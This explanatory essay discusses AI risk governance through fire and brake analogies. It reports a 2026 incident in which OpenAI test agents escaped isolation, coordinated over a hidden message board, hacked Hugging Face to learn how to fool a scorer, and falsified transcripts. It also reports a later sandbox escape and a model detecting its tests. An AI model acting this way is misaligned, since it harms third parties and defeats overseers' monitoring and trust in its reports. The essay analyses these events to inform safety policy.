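The best-documented failure happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Some found ways to contact each other, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

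| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and the security team starts to repair it |
| 8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
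| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it traces the intrusion to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that it was responsible |

Hugging Face therefore announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that on 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion affected its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it had caused the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that they were already invalid.

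OpenAI missed several warnings in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The most instructive was the repair in early July, when the security team closed one route and the rebuilding happened to wipe the message board. The people in charge of the repair didn't know the board existed, though colleagues had seen an agent using it in May. Agents found another way to communicate on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, whereas a fire doesn't search for a way around a wall.

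### Finding the cause

OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike (OpenAI, 2026). It also invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. The three researchers published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. They realised it was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. A few agents refused to take part.

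Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The usual explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in late July, was that they were looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's data. The agents could already produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would reject any they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI reports that the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing.

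The remedy depends on the agents' motive. Hiding the answers better might be enough if they only wanted the answers, but OpenAI has to change how it trains them if they will go to great lengths to satisfy whatever they imagine the scorer wants. OpenAI's analysis supports the second explanation. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 percent of the problems discussed on the message board. The agents seldom gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating.

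AI agents can falsify the evidence that investigators rely on, which a fire cannot do. About 7 percent of the transcripts that the outside investigators evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done. The trials were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the false records were meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. But the investigators relied on the same transcripts, so the false records could have misled them too. It helped that the agents made little apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem.

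The investigation had other limits. The outside researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident or what it planned to do next. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They wrote that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report leaves out the exact instructions it gave the agents. After the Triangle fire, New York's commission did not need the factory owners' permission to investigate. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access to the models and training data.

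### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out plans for stronger security, closer monitoring, better alignment and a central process for responding to incidents. OpenAI now requires monitoring systems to check the reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models use tools in training or tests. If one of the most serious alarms goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and it temporarily paused some of its other training.

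Some of these are like smoke alarms and others are like building codes. OpenAI already had several of them but had not used them in the tests. OpenAI says that the agents' tendency to attack its infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result doesn't show how well the monitoring would detect a different one.

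### Who would be the fire department?

Three features of a fire department matter for the comparison with AI. People pay for it before there is a fire, since it would be too late to hire and train a crew once one started. They share it because a fire in one house threatens the neighbours, including those who would rather not pay. And although fires injure firefighters, they don't take over fire engines or give crews false orders, as an AI system might.

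London took a long time to reach this arrangement. Insurance companies paid for its main fire brigade until a huge warehouse fire in 1861 convinced them they could no longer afford it. Parliament created a public brigade in 1865.

Computer security developed in a similar way. In 1988 a program that copied itself disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The American government soon funded an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, and many countries now have similar teams. They are probably the closest equivalent of a fire department for AI, because they are permanent and help victims they have no stake in. But they mostly advise and coordinate, and they cannot enter an AI company and shut down a model. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute study and test advanced models, but they have no general power to stop a company either.

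In July the companies did most of this work themselves. In the fire comparison, Hugging Face was the neighbour whose house caught fire, while OpenAI owned the house where the fire started, ran the main fire brigade and employed most of the investigators. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) had warned against "Prometheans" who want to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". Unlike a public brigade, OpenAI knew its own systems and could switch off the agents, but it also had a reason to keep testing and to describe its failures kindly. Towns deal with this conflict of interest by letting owners install their own sprinklers and having a public inspector check them.

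The first two features of a fire department could carry over to AI. Governments can fund a response team in advance, and the attack on Hugging Face shows why other companies would want to share one. But the neighbours would be harder to define. Fire spreads to the next building, so a town can have its own brigade, whereas software can copy itself or be copied to another continent and run there within minutes. A local response team would be of little use unless it could get help abroad immediately.

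An AI that acts strategically is a bigger problem, though fire departments have some experience with strategic opponents. Arsonists choose when to set fires and hide the evidence, and arson causes more fires today than either electronics or appliances, according to The Roots of Progress. Towns rely on the police and the threat of prison to deal with arsonists. It isn't clear that either would deter an AI, and a clever enough one could wait until its responders were busy elsewhere.

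The third feature is the most likely to fail. The agents in July gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research computers, while defenders increasingly use AI in their own work. OpenAI plans to use its models to test continually whether its barriers hold, which makes sense because people cannot check everything as fast as the agents act. But if those models shared the faults of the ones they were guarding, the defenses could fail too, like a fire station catching fire. Responders could reduce this danger by using models from a different developer, simpler software, and machines that they can disconnect by hand.

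### Does the incident show that learning works?

On the hopeful view, the OpenAI incident suggests that society can learn to handle AI as it learned to handle fire. The damage was limited, investigators worked out much of the cause within about six weeks, and OpenAI changed its procedures. The company called the incident a *warning shot*, meaning one that falls short of catastrophe but reveals a larger danger. Many of the failures were ordinary ones that organisations know how to correct, such as leaving safeguards switched off and not passing on a warning. If other developers copy the remedies, one company's accident will have made all of them safer, just as the Triangle fire made factories safer even where the owners had never locked a door.

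The cautious view is that people learned to deal with agents that were easy to study. These agents wrote down their plans in readable words, and they were trying to fool a scorer. A far more capable system trying to avoid being switched off would have reason to hide its plans, and it might behave well in every test until people could no longer stop it. Remedies that worked on the July agents could then fail without anybody noticing. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that future incidents may not resemble this one.

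The hopeful view is stronger for systems like today's, because their failures are still recoverable and the fixes are clear. It is weaker for superintelligence, since surviving one accident doesn't prove that people would survive a worse one. The incident does give some indication of how much time people might have to respond. The agents took about two and a half days to get from their new message board into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took another eight days to notice. Its new 30-minute limit would have been fast enough in July if the alarm had sounded, but nobody knows how long a much more capable system would need.

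## Would anything serve as a fire alarm for AI?

OpenAI's alarms alert its own staff to what one of its models is doing. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that there will never be an alarm that alerts everyone at once that it is time to act on AGI, and that people who wait for one will wait too long.

His argument runs as follows:

1. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Yudkowsky could not remember a single time when he had left a building because of an alarm and there had been a real fire.
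2. People nevertheless leave when an alarm rings and often stay when they see smoke, so the alarm must do more than inform them. It makes leaving socially safe. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.
3. No event will do this for AGI, because people will be able to explain away every sign short of AGI itself.
4. Anyone who puts off acting until such an event will therefore probably act too late.

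Yudkowsky supports the third step with examples from history. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. If the people doing the work could not foresee these advances, outsiders were even less likely to.

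Signs of progress in AI are also ambiguous. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned how good computers had become, but also that chess takes less general intelligence than they had thought. Someone who wanted to stay calm could consider only the second lesson, and could do the same after every later success.

Yudkowsky also suggested a test of why people hesitate to act. People would imagine that everyone on Earth gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years and agrees on what to do in that case. If acting would then feel easy, even though the odds are the same as before, he concludes that other people's opinions are holding them back rather than uncertainty about AGI.

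### The smoke-filled room

The evidence for the second step is an experiment that psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire, let smoke into the room through a vent, and waited up to six minutes for someone to report it. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and the rest sat in groups of three students who had not been told about it.

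| Who was in the room | Number of trials | Trials in which a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 75% |
| One student and two passive actors | 10 | 10% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |

If the students in groups of three had behaved like those on their own, somebody would have reported the smoke in about 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³). In five of the eight groups, nobody did, even when the smoke made them cough. Eight groups are too few to give a precise rate, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

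*Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) quotes a passage from the original paper in which the students who stayed said they had decided there wasn't a fire. They didn't say they had been embarrassed. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. They may have been wrong about that, just as the students in the crime experiments may have been wrong about how much the metaphor influenced them.

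Latané and Darley thought each student saw the others looking calm and concluded there was no danger. In Yudkowsky's version, people suspect a fire but don't want to look frightened. People who fear embarrassment need permission to act, while people who have misread the danger need better evidence or need to see somebody else taking it seriously.

An earlier experiment by the same psychologists fits neither explanation well. Participants heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Those who thought four other people could also hear it were much less likely to help than those who thought they were the only one. They couldn't see one another, so calm faces couldn't mislead them, and they had less reason to worry about how they looked. Perhaps each assumed somebody else would help.

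Later research supports the basic finding but shows its limits. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the results of experiments with more than 7,000 participants and found that people are less likely to help when others are present, but that this effect is weaker in plainly dangerous emergencies. In a 2019 study, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

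People can easily recognise a fight, but they may mistake smoke from a vent for steam. The smoke-filled room is therefore a reasonable comparison for AGI as long as people can't tell how dangerous AGI is. It gives less reason to expect them to do nothing once the danger is obvious. Yudkowsky would reply that with AGI, the danger becomes obvious too late.

### Do fire alarms work like that?

Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that fire alarms do what Yudkowsky describes even for fires, though she doesn't claim that there will be a fire alarm for AGI. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm was ringing as well. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed where they were. The psychologist in charge never wrote it up, so it is little more than an anecdote. In another filmed test, people who heard a fire alarm waited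 for instructions, and moved quickly once someone in a safety vest told them to go. Grace also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

She suggests several other reasons why people leave when an alarm rings. It wakes them up or tells them about a fire they can't see, and the noise is unbearable. In a school or dormitory, they also know they will get into trouble if they stay. Someone made that rule long before any fire, and writing a safety rule in an office doesn't make a person look frightened.

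An alarm also gives people a reason to act that doesn't depend on their own judgment. Grace thinks her housemates would find her more reasonable if she searched the house because of an alarm than because she thought she smelled smoke. Survey results and striking demonstrations can likewise support someone who worries about AI. Each makes speaking up a little easier, so they can help without coming all at once in one dramatic event.

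Grace also doubts that fear of looking afraid is the main obstacle. She finds many other things hard to do in front of a group, such as wearing a cape or correcting a professor's equation. She expects it would be just as hard to walk out of the room because hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window, although nobody would think that cowardly. She suggests that whoever leaves first is in effect asking the others to follow, and that it is painful if they don't.

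The groups may have been reasonable to wait. Two other people who seem unworried are some evidence that nothing is wrong, and people on their own may get alarmed too easily. Grace still guesses that there is somewhat more social pressure against showing fear than in favour of it.

### How concern spreads without an alarm

People have acted on several dangers that had no obvious alarm. In the 1970s a few biologists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their concern led to a conference at Asilomar in California that set limits on the research, though other scientists objected until the end. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that chemicals in spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned those chemicals from spray cans. Grace points out that somebody must have been worried enough to investigate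 before the report was written.

The ozone case also suggests that an alarm can help. Scientists announced in 1985 that there was a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals worldwide. But governments had signed a general treaty on the ozone layer shortly before the announcement, so they had already begun to act.

Grace thinks that concern usually grows because each person who shows it makes it easier for the next person to do so. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how much this kind of spread can depend on a single person. Suppose ten people are in a room. The first will leave without any encouragement, the second will leave once one person has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on, until all ten have left. But if the second person needs to see two people go, the first leaves alone and the other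 nine stay. Because groups with almost the same opinions can behave so differently, it is hard to predict whether a warning will spread.

Once some people are outside, Grace expects them and the people still inside to start disliking each other. Those outside support one another and stop caring what those inside think. This makes it easier for others to join them, but it also makes people's views of the danger depend on which side they are on, as happened with climate change.

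She advises making concern easier to express. People can speak up first, react to other people's worries with curiosity instead of laughter, and discuss them in small groups. They can also build an alarm by choosing measurable signs of danger before anyone has a reason to play them down, and getting the relevant authorities to agree on which precautions to take if each sign appears. A company could appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with the power to order staff to set a project aside.

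Yudkowsky wants people to act on what they already know, because he expects the evidence to look much the same until the end. Grace expects the evidence and the discussion to keep developing, and tells people to follow both while allowing for a bias towards calm. She is not much more optimistic about the result, and writes in a note that she suspects the world will act together on AI too late.

### A resignation in September 2026

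On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate what the company could build.

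In his post, he wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If that is true, outsiders who took comfort from the industry's calm were making the same mistake as the students in the smoke-filled room.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work, publicly agreed with him. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He said the risk from present models is low, but he was worried about a superintelligence produced by AI that improves itself, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning one. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking only for himself, wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority inside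 AI companies.

Politicians joined in the next day. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called AI a "catastrophic risk" on a daytime talk show, while Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said Americans wanted to ban superintelligence. Cruz recalled that Elon Musk had told him the year before that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10 to 20 percent, so he had already heard about the danger from a prominent person in the industry.

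Coxon's post contained little new evidence about AI, but afterwards current employees and politicians from opposite parties were discussing extinction in public, which is roughly what an alarm does in Yudkowsky's theory. The post also fits Grace's view that a social event, such as Stephen Hawking saying he was worried, is more like a fire alarm than a technical breakthrough is, because a person takes responsibility for judging the danger. The attack on Hugging Face in July was much better evidence than the post of what AI agents can do. Coxon thought such warning shots had made American companies more likely to agree with each other to slow down.

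But people in the industry were already speaking openly. In July several of its leaders had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, two of Anthropic's founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the statement said that industry, government and society may need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, and that competition makes it hard for a company to do this alone. Employees who supported Coxon in September took a smaller social risk than they would have a year earlier.

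Not everyone accepted that the danger was real. In a CNN report that Scripps News republished, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said that building a deadly virus is like assembling Lego without instructions, and that laws need a chain of physical evidence. Both objected to the argument itself, so it would be unfair to treat them as bystanders pretending to be calm. Their disagreement supports Yudkowsky's prediction that experts will keep disputing every sign.

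In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist at The American Conservative recalls hiding under his school desk during nuclear drills and later hearing that climate change would end civilisation. These experiences made him sceptical about AI, but he writes that too many people who know more than he does are very worried, "and that means something". He treats their fear as evidence, as Latané and Darley's explanation would predict, rather than as permission to be afraid. He still wants the scientists to explain exactly what they are afraid of.

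### What the polls can show

If Coxon had changed public opinion, polls from before and after his resignation should differ. In February 2026, 63 percent of American adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the results that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published in October.

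| Poll | When, in 2026 | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | published in October | 64% | 8% |

These polls show no increase. Pew's respondents could also answer "not sure", and 16 percent did. Excluding them would raise Pew's figure to 75 percent, above the October figure. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so this isn't evidence of a fall either, but most Americans evidently thought AI was moving too fast before Coxon said so.

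Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart on AI. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. By then, President Trump had come out against slowing down. The polls' different wording could explain some of the wider gap, but Grace would expect the parties to diverge once a danger becomes a partisan issue.

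In Yudkowsky's theory, however, an alarm works by letting people know that others share their worry, and it doesn't need to change their own views. The most useful poll would therefore ask Americans what they think other Americans believe. The closest evidence is a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In that poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People who know that industry leaders hold this opinion have little reason to feel foolish for sharing it. In the same poll, 55 percent said a slowdown would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad.

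By this measure, Americans had a good deal of shared permission to worry about AI by late September, but there was less sign of action. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with bringing three senators from opposite sides behind one bill. But the Straits Times reported later that month that little federal action had followed such calls, and that the House was in recess until November. Congress seldom passes a law within weeks, so the delay doesn't prove that permission made no difference.

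### An alarm without an exit

When a fire alarm rings, people know where to go because somebody put in stairs and exit signs beforehand. Anyone who leaves is also safe, even if others stay. Coxon left Anthropic, but if he is right about the danger, he is no safer than the colleagues who stayed.

By his account, those colleagues understand the danger and stay because they believe their competitors would be less responsible. If so, Anthropic's staff already share and openly express the belief Yudkowsky thought was missing, that AI could kill everyone, and they haven't stopped, so embarrassment can't be what holds them back. An alarm works in a smoke-filled room because each person wants to leave once they know the others won't laugh, but a company in a race may want to continue even if every competitor admits the danger.

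People who agree that AI is dangerous also disagree about what to do. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, while "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for the option to buy time. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares three ways to slow down. Companies could restrain themselves, but they fear losing ground to rivals. If a model reached a dangerous level, independent inspectors could stop the company until it proved it could control the model. Governments could limit the computing power companies use for training, but engineers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power.

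The public is no closer to agreement. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. In an earlier Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development, but they split almost evenly on whether the industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) or Congress (24 percent) should oversee it. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party to handle AI.

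The inspectors' checkpoints come closest to the alarm Grace proposes, since each would tie a warning sign to an action everyone had accepted beforehand. But they depend on tests that detect the danger, and Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Unlike smoke, which sets off a detector whether or not anyone is checking, a model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over.

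Yudkowsky's thought experiment about hesitation has the same gap. He asks people to imagine that everyone agrees on the odds of AGI and on what to do about it. If acting then feels easier, that may be because there is an agreed plan, not because people no longer fear embarrassment. Even a perfect alarm would only create agreement about the danger. Governments and companies would still have to decide what each warning requires, who checks compliance, and how to stop a company from gaining by ignoring the warning. They would have to do most of this before the alarm rang.

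## Does AI lack brakes?

People who compare AI to a car without brakes may mean that nobody can stop the development of more powerful systems, or that nobody could stop a powerful system already running. Either can be true without the other. A company might be able to switch off its own model in seconds but have no way to stop its competitors from training theirs. A government might be able to ban the training of larger models but be unable to stop a model that had already copied itself onto computers abroad.

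### Brakes, steering wheels and fog

Geoffrey Hinton thinks a brake is the wrong comparison for regulation. He told a conference in Geneva in 2026 that opponents of regulation describe unregulated AI as the accelerator and regulation as the brake. "They want a very fast car with no steering wheel," he said, according to Digital Journal's *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026). Some rules are indeed more like steering. A law requiring companies to prevent their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon would affect what the models do more than how soon better ones appear.

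People who agree that AI needs steering can disagree about who should steer. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, asked for "steady hands at the wheel" in September 2026 while arguing against an emergency law. He wanted technology companies to take the lead. Steering also depends on speed, because a driver who goes too fast can't take a bend even if the wheel works well.

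Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, compares AI development to driving on a winding mountain road in fog. "There might be a precipice behind that fog," he said in Montreal (Lowey, 2024, *AI development is like speeding in a car*). He says that human-level AI could be a few years or decades away, that scientists don't yet know how to make it safe, and that governments should take precautions because of this uncertainty. Because Bengio says only that the precipice might be there, someone who doubts the danger can accept his comparison more easily than Tegmark's asteroid, but it leaves open how much to slow down.

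In late September 2026, around the time of his summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Earlier that month he had written that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", so he evidently thinks the brakes exist but the country shouldn't use them.

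### How far a car travels before it stops

A driver in real fog has to be able to stop within the distance they can see. The distance a car needs is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the driver's reaction time and *a* is how quickly the brakes slow the car. The first term is the distance the car covers before the driver presses the pedal, and the second is the distance it covers afterwards. The table assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is realistic on a dry road.

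| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 14 m | 35 m |
| 65 km/h | 27 m | 23 m | 50 m |
| 100 km/h | 42 m | 55 m | 97 m |
| 130 km/h | 54 m | 93 m | 147 m |

Someone who can see 50 metres ahead should therefore drive no faster than about 65 km/h. Better brakes would help, but even if they stopped the car instantly, the driver would have to stay below 120 km/h, because at that speed the car covers 50 metres before the driver reacts.

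With AI, the reaction time is the delay between the first sign of danger and a decision to stop. Dario Amodei warned on 12 September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Eleven weeks later there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). If Amodei can see at most twelve months ahead, and Congress needs two years to pass a law and put it into force, AI is advancing too fast for a law to stop it in time.

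A car keeps a steady speed while its driver reacts, but some measures of AI capability have grown exponentially. If a capability doubles every *T* months, a delay of *D* months multiplies it by

2^(D/T)

With a doubling time of four months, a year's delay means three doublings, or an eightfold rise.

| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
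| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's *time horizon*. METR compares models' performance on a set of tasks, mostly in software, with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. An eightfold rise would take a model from two-hour tasks to sixteen-hour ones, or about two working days. METR's results for 2019 to 2025 suggested a doubling time of about seven months, and several 2026 estimates put it at about four months.

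Recent values are uncertain because METR has too few very long tasks to measure the best models' limits. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it could say only that the horizon of one leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours. The time horizon also doesn't measure danger. A model with a 16-hour horizon is not eight times as likely to cause a disaster as one with a two-hour horizon, and it still fails at half of 16-hour tasks.

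### One road, many drivers

A car has one driver, who can stop it alone, but many companies are developing advanced AI, and each can stop only its own work. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that they are moving fast because of competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

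Sacks is right that each company has a brake, but Rodriguez explains why nobody wants to be the first to use it. A company that holds back a model for even a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. If OpenAI stopped for a month today, its rivals would gain about a month. But if a rival had an AI that could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies could work around the clock and do several months' worth of research during that pause. OpenAI allowed for this competitive pressure in its 2025 safety framework, where it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

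When officials show a yellow flag in Formula 1, all drivers must slow down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake, so no driver loses a place by being careful. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull in AI releases that August to this, but conceded that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. It is also imperfect because nobody can monitor every AI developer worldwide or punish those that pull ahead, as racing officials can with drivers.

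In one respect, the car comparison makes stopping seem more disruptive than it would be. When a car stops, its passengers stop too, but people could keep using today's models during a pause in building more powerful ones.

### Which brakes did people use in 2026?

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic weakens its promise to pause |
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
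| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved the release of a model |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 30 November | Amodei calls for a law and announces a delay to Anthropic's next model |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the February version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company is therefore least likely to stop when competitors are close, which is also when it is most tempted to skimp on safety.

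OpenAI's two-week pause in August followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, the company continued training on a smaller scale to test its new safeguards, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring, one of the safeguards, uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

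In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. Training resumed after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. A capability that doubles every four months grows by about 6 percent in 11 days. OpenAI evidently can stop, and it used the time well, but this was a short stop by one company.

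OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised. Cancelling a release protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally or training a successor.

In his September essay, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, and for companies to coordinate the pace of development and governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The headline was premature, because endorsing a slower pace doesn't slow development. The White House accord, in which the companies agreed to "self-police", was voluntary.

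By 30 November Amodei had concluded that only a law could bind everyone. That day he announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next main model by at least six weeks, to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a need for stronger safeguards, not to any incident. Smaller experiments continued. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if they had not made enough progress by January.

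He suggested that the law should require risk assessments and independent audits, and that the government might have the power to block a model's training or release. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This wait would apply directly to the process Rodriguez worries about, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

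Like LeCun in 2023, Sacks objected that such rules would keep smaller companies out. An audit costs about the same whether a company has one product or fifty, and a start-up may not be able to afford one. Lawmakers could exempt small models, but Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates worry about those too, because users can download them and remove their safeguards. From the other side, Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an example of responsible behaviour. Its rivals may copy the racing as well as the responsible behaviour.

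### Would rivals gain?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes about this subject in a personal capacity. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues for "building the brakes", meaning giving humanity the option to slow or stop AI development if safety requires it. Safety research takes time. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe, and that stage is powerful enough to kill everyone, everyone dies. Carlsmith thinks people who accept that this could happen but reject serious restraint are in effect planning to die if it does.

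He argues more strongly for having the option than for using it at any particular moment, just as a driver who sees a clear road ahead would still refuse to buy a car without brakes. But ordinary drivers aren't racing each other, and a common objection to restraint in AI is that rivals would gain. Johnson told CNN that if the United States stopped, "China will overlap us."

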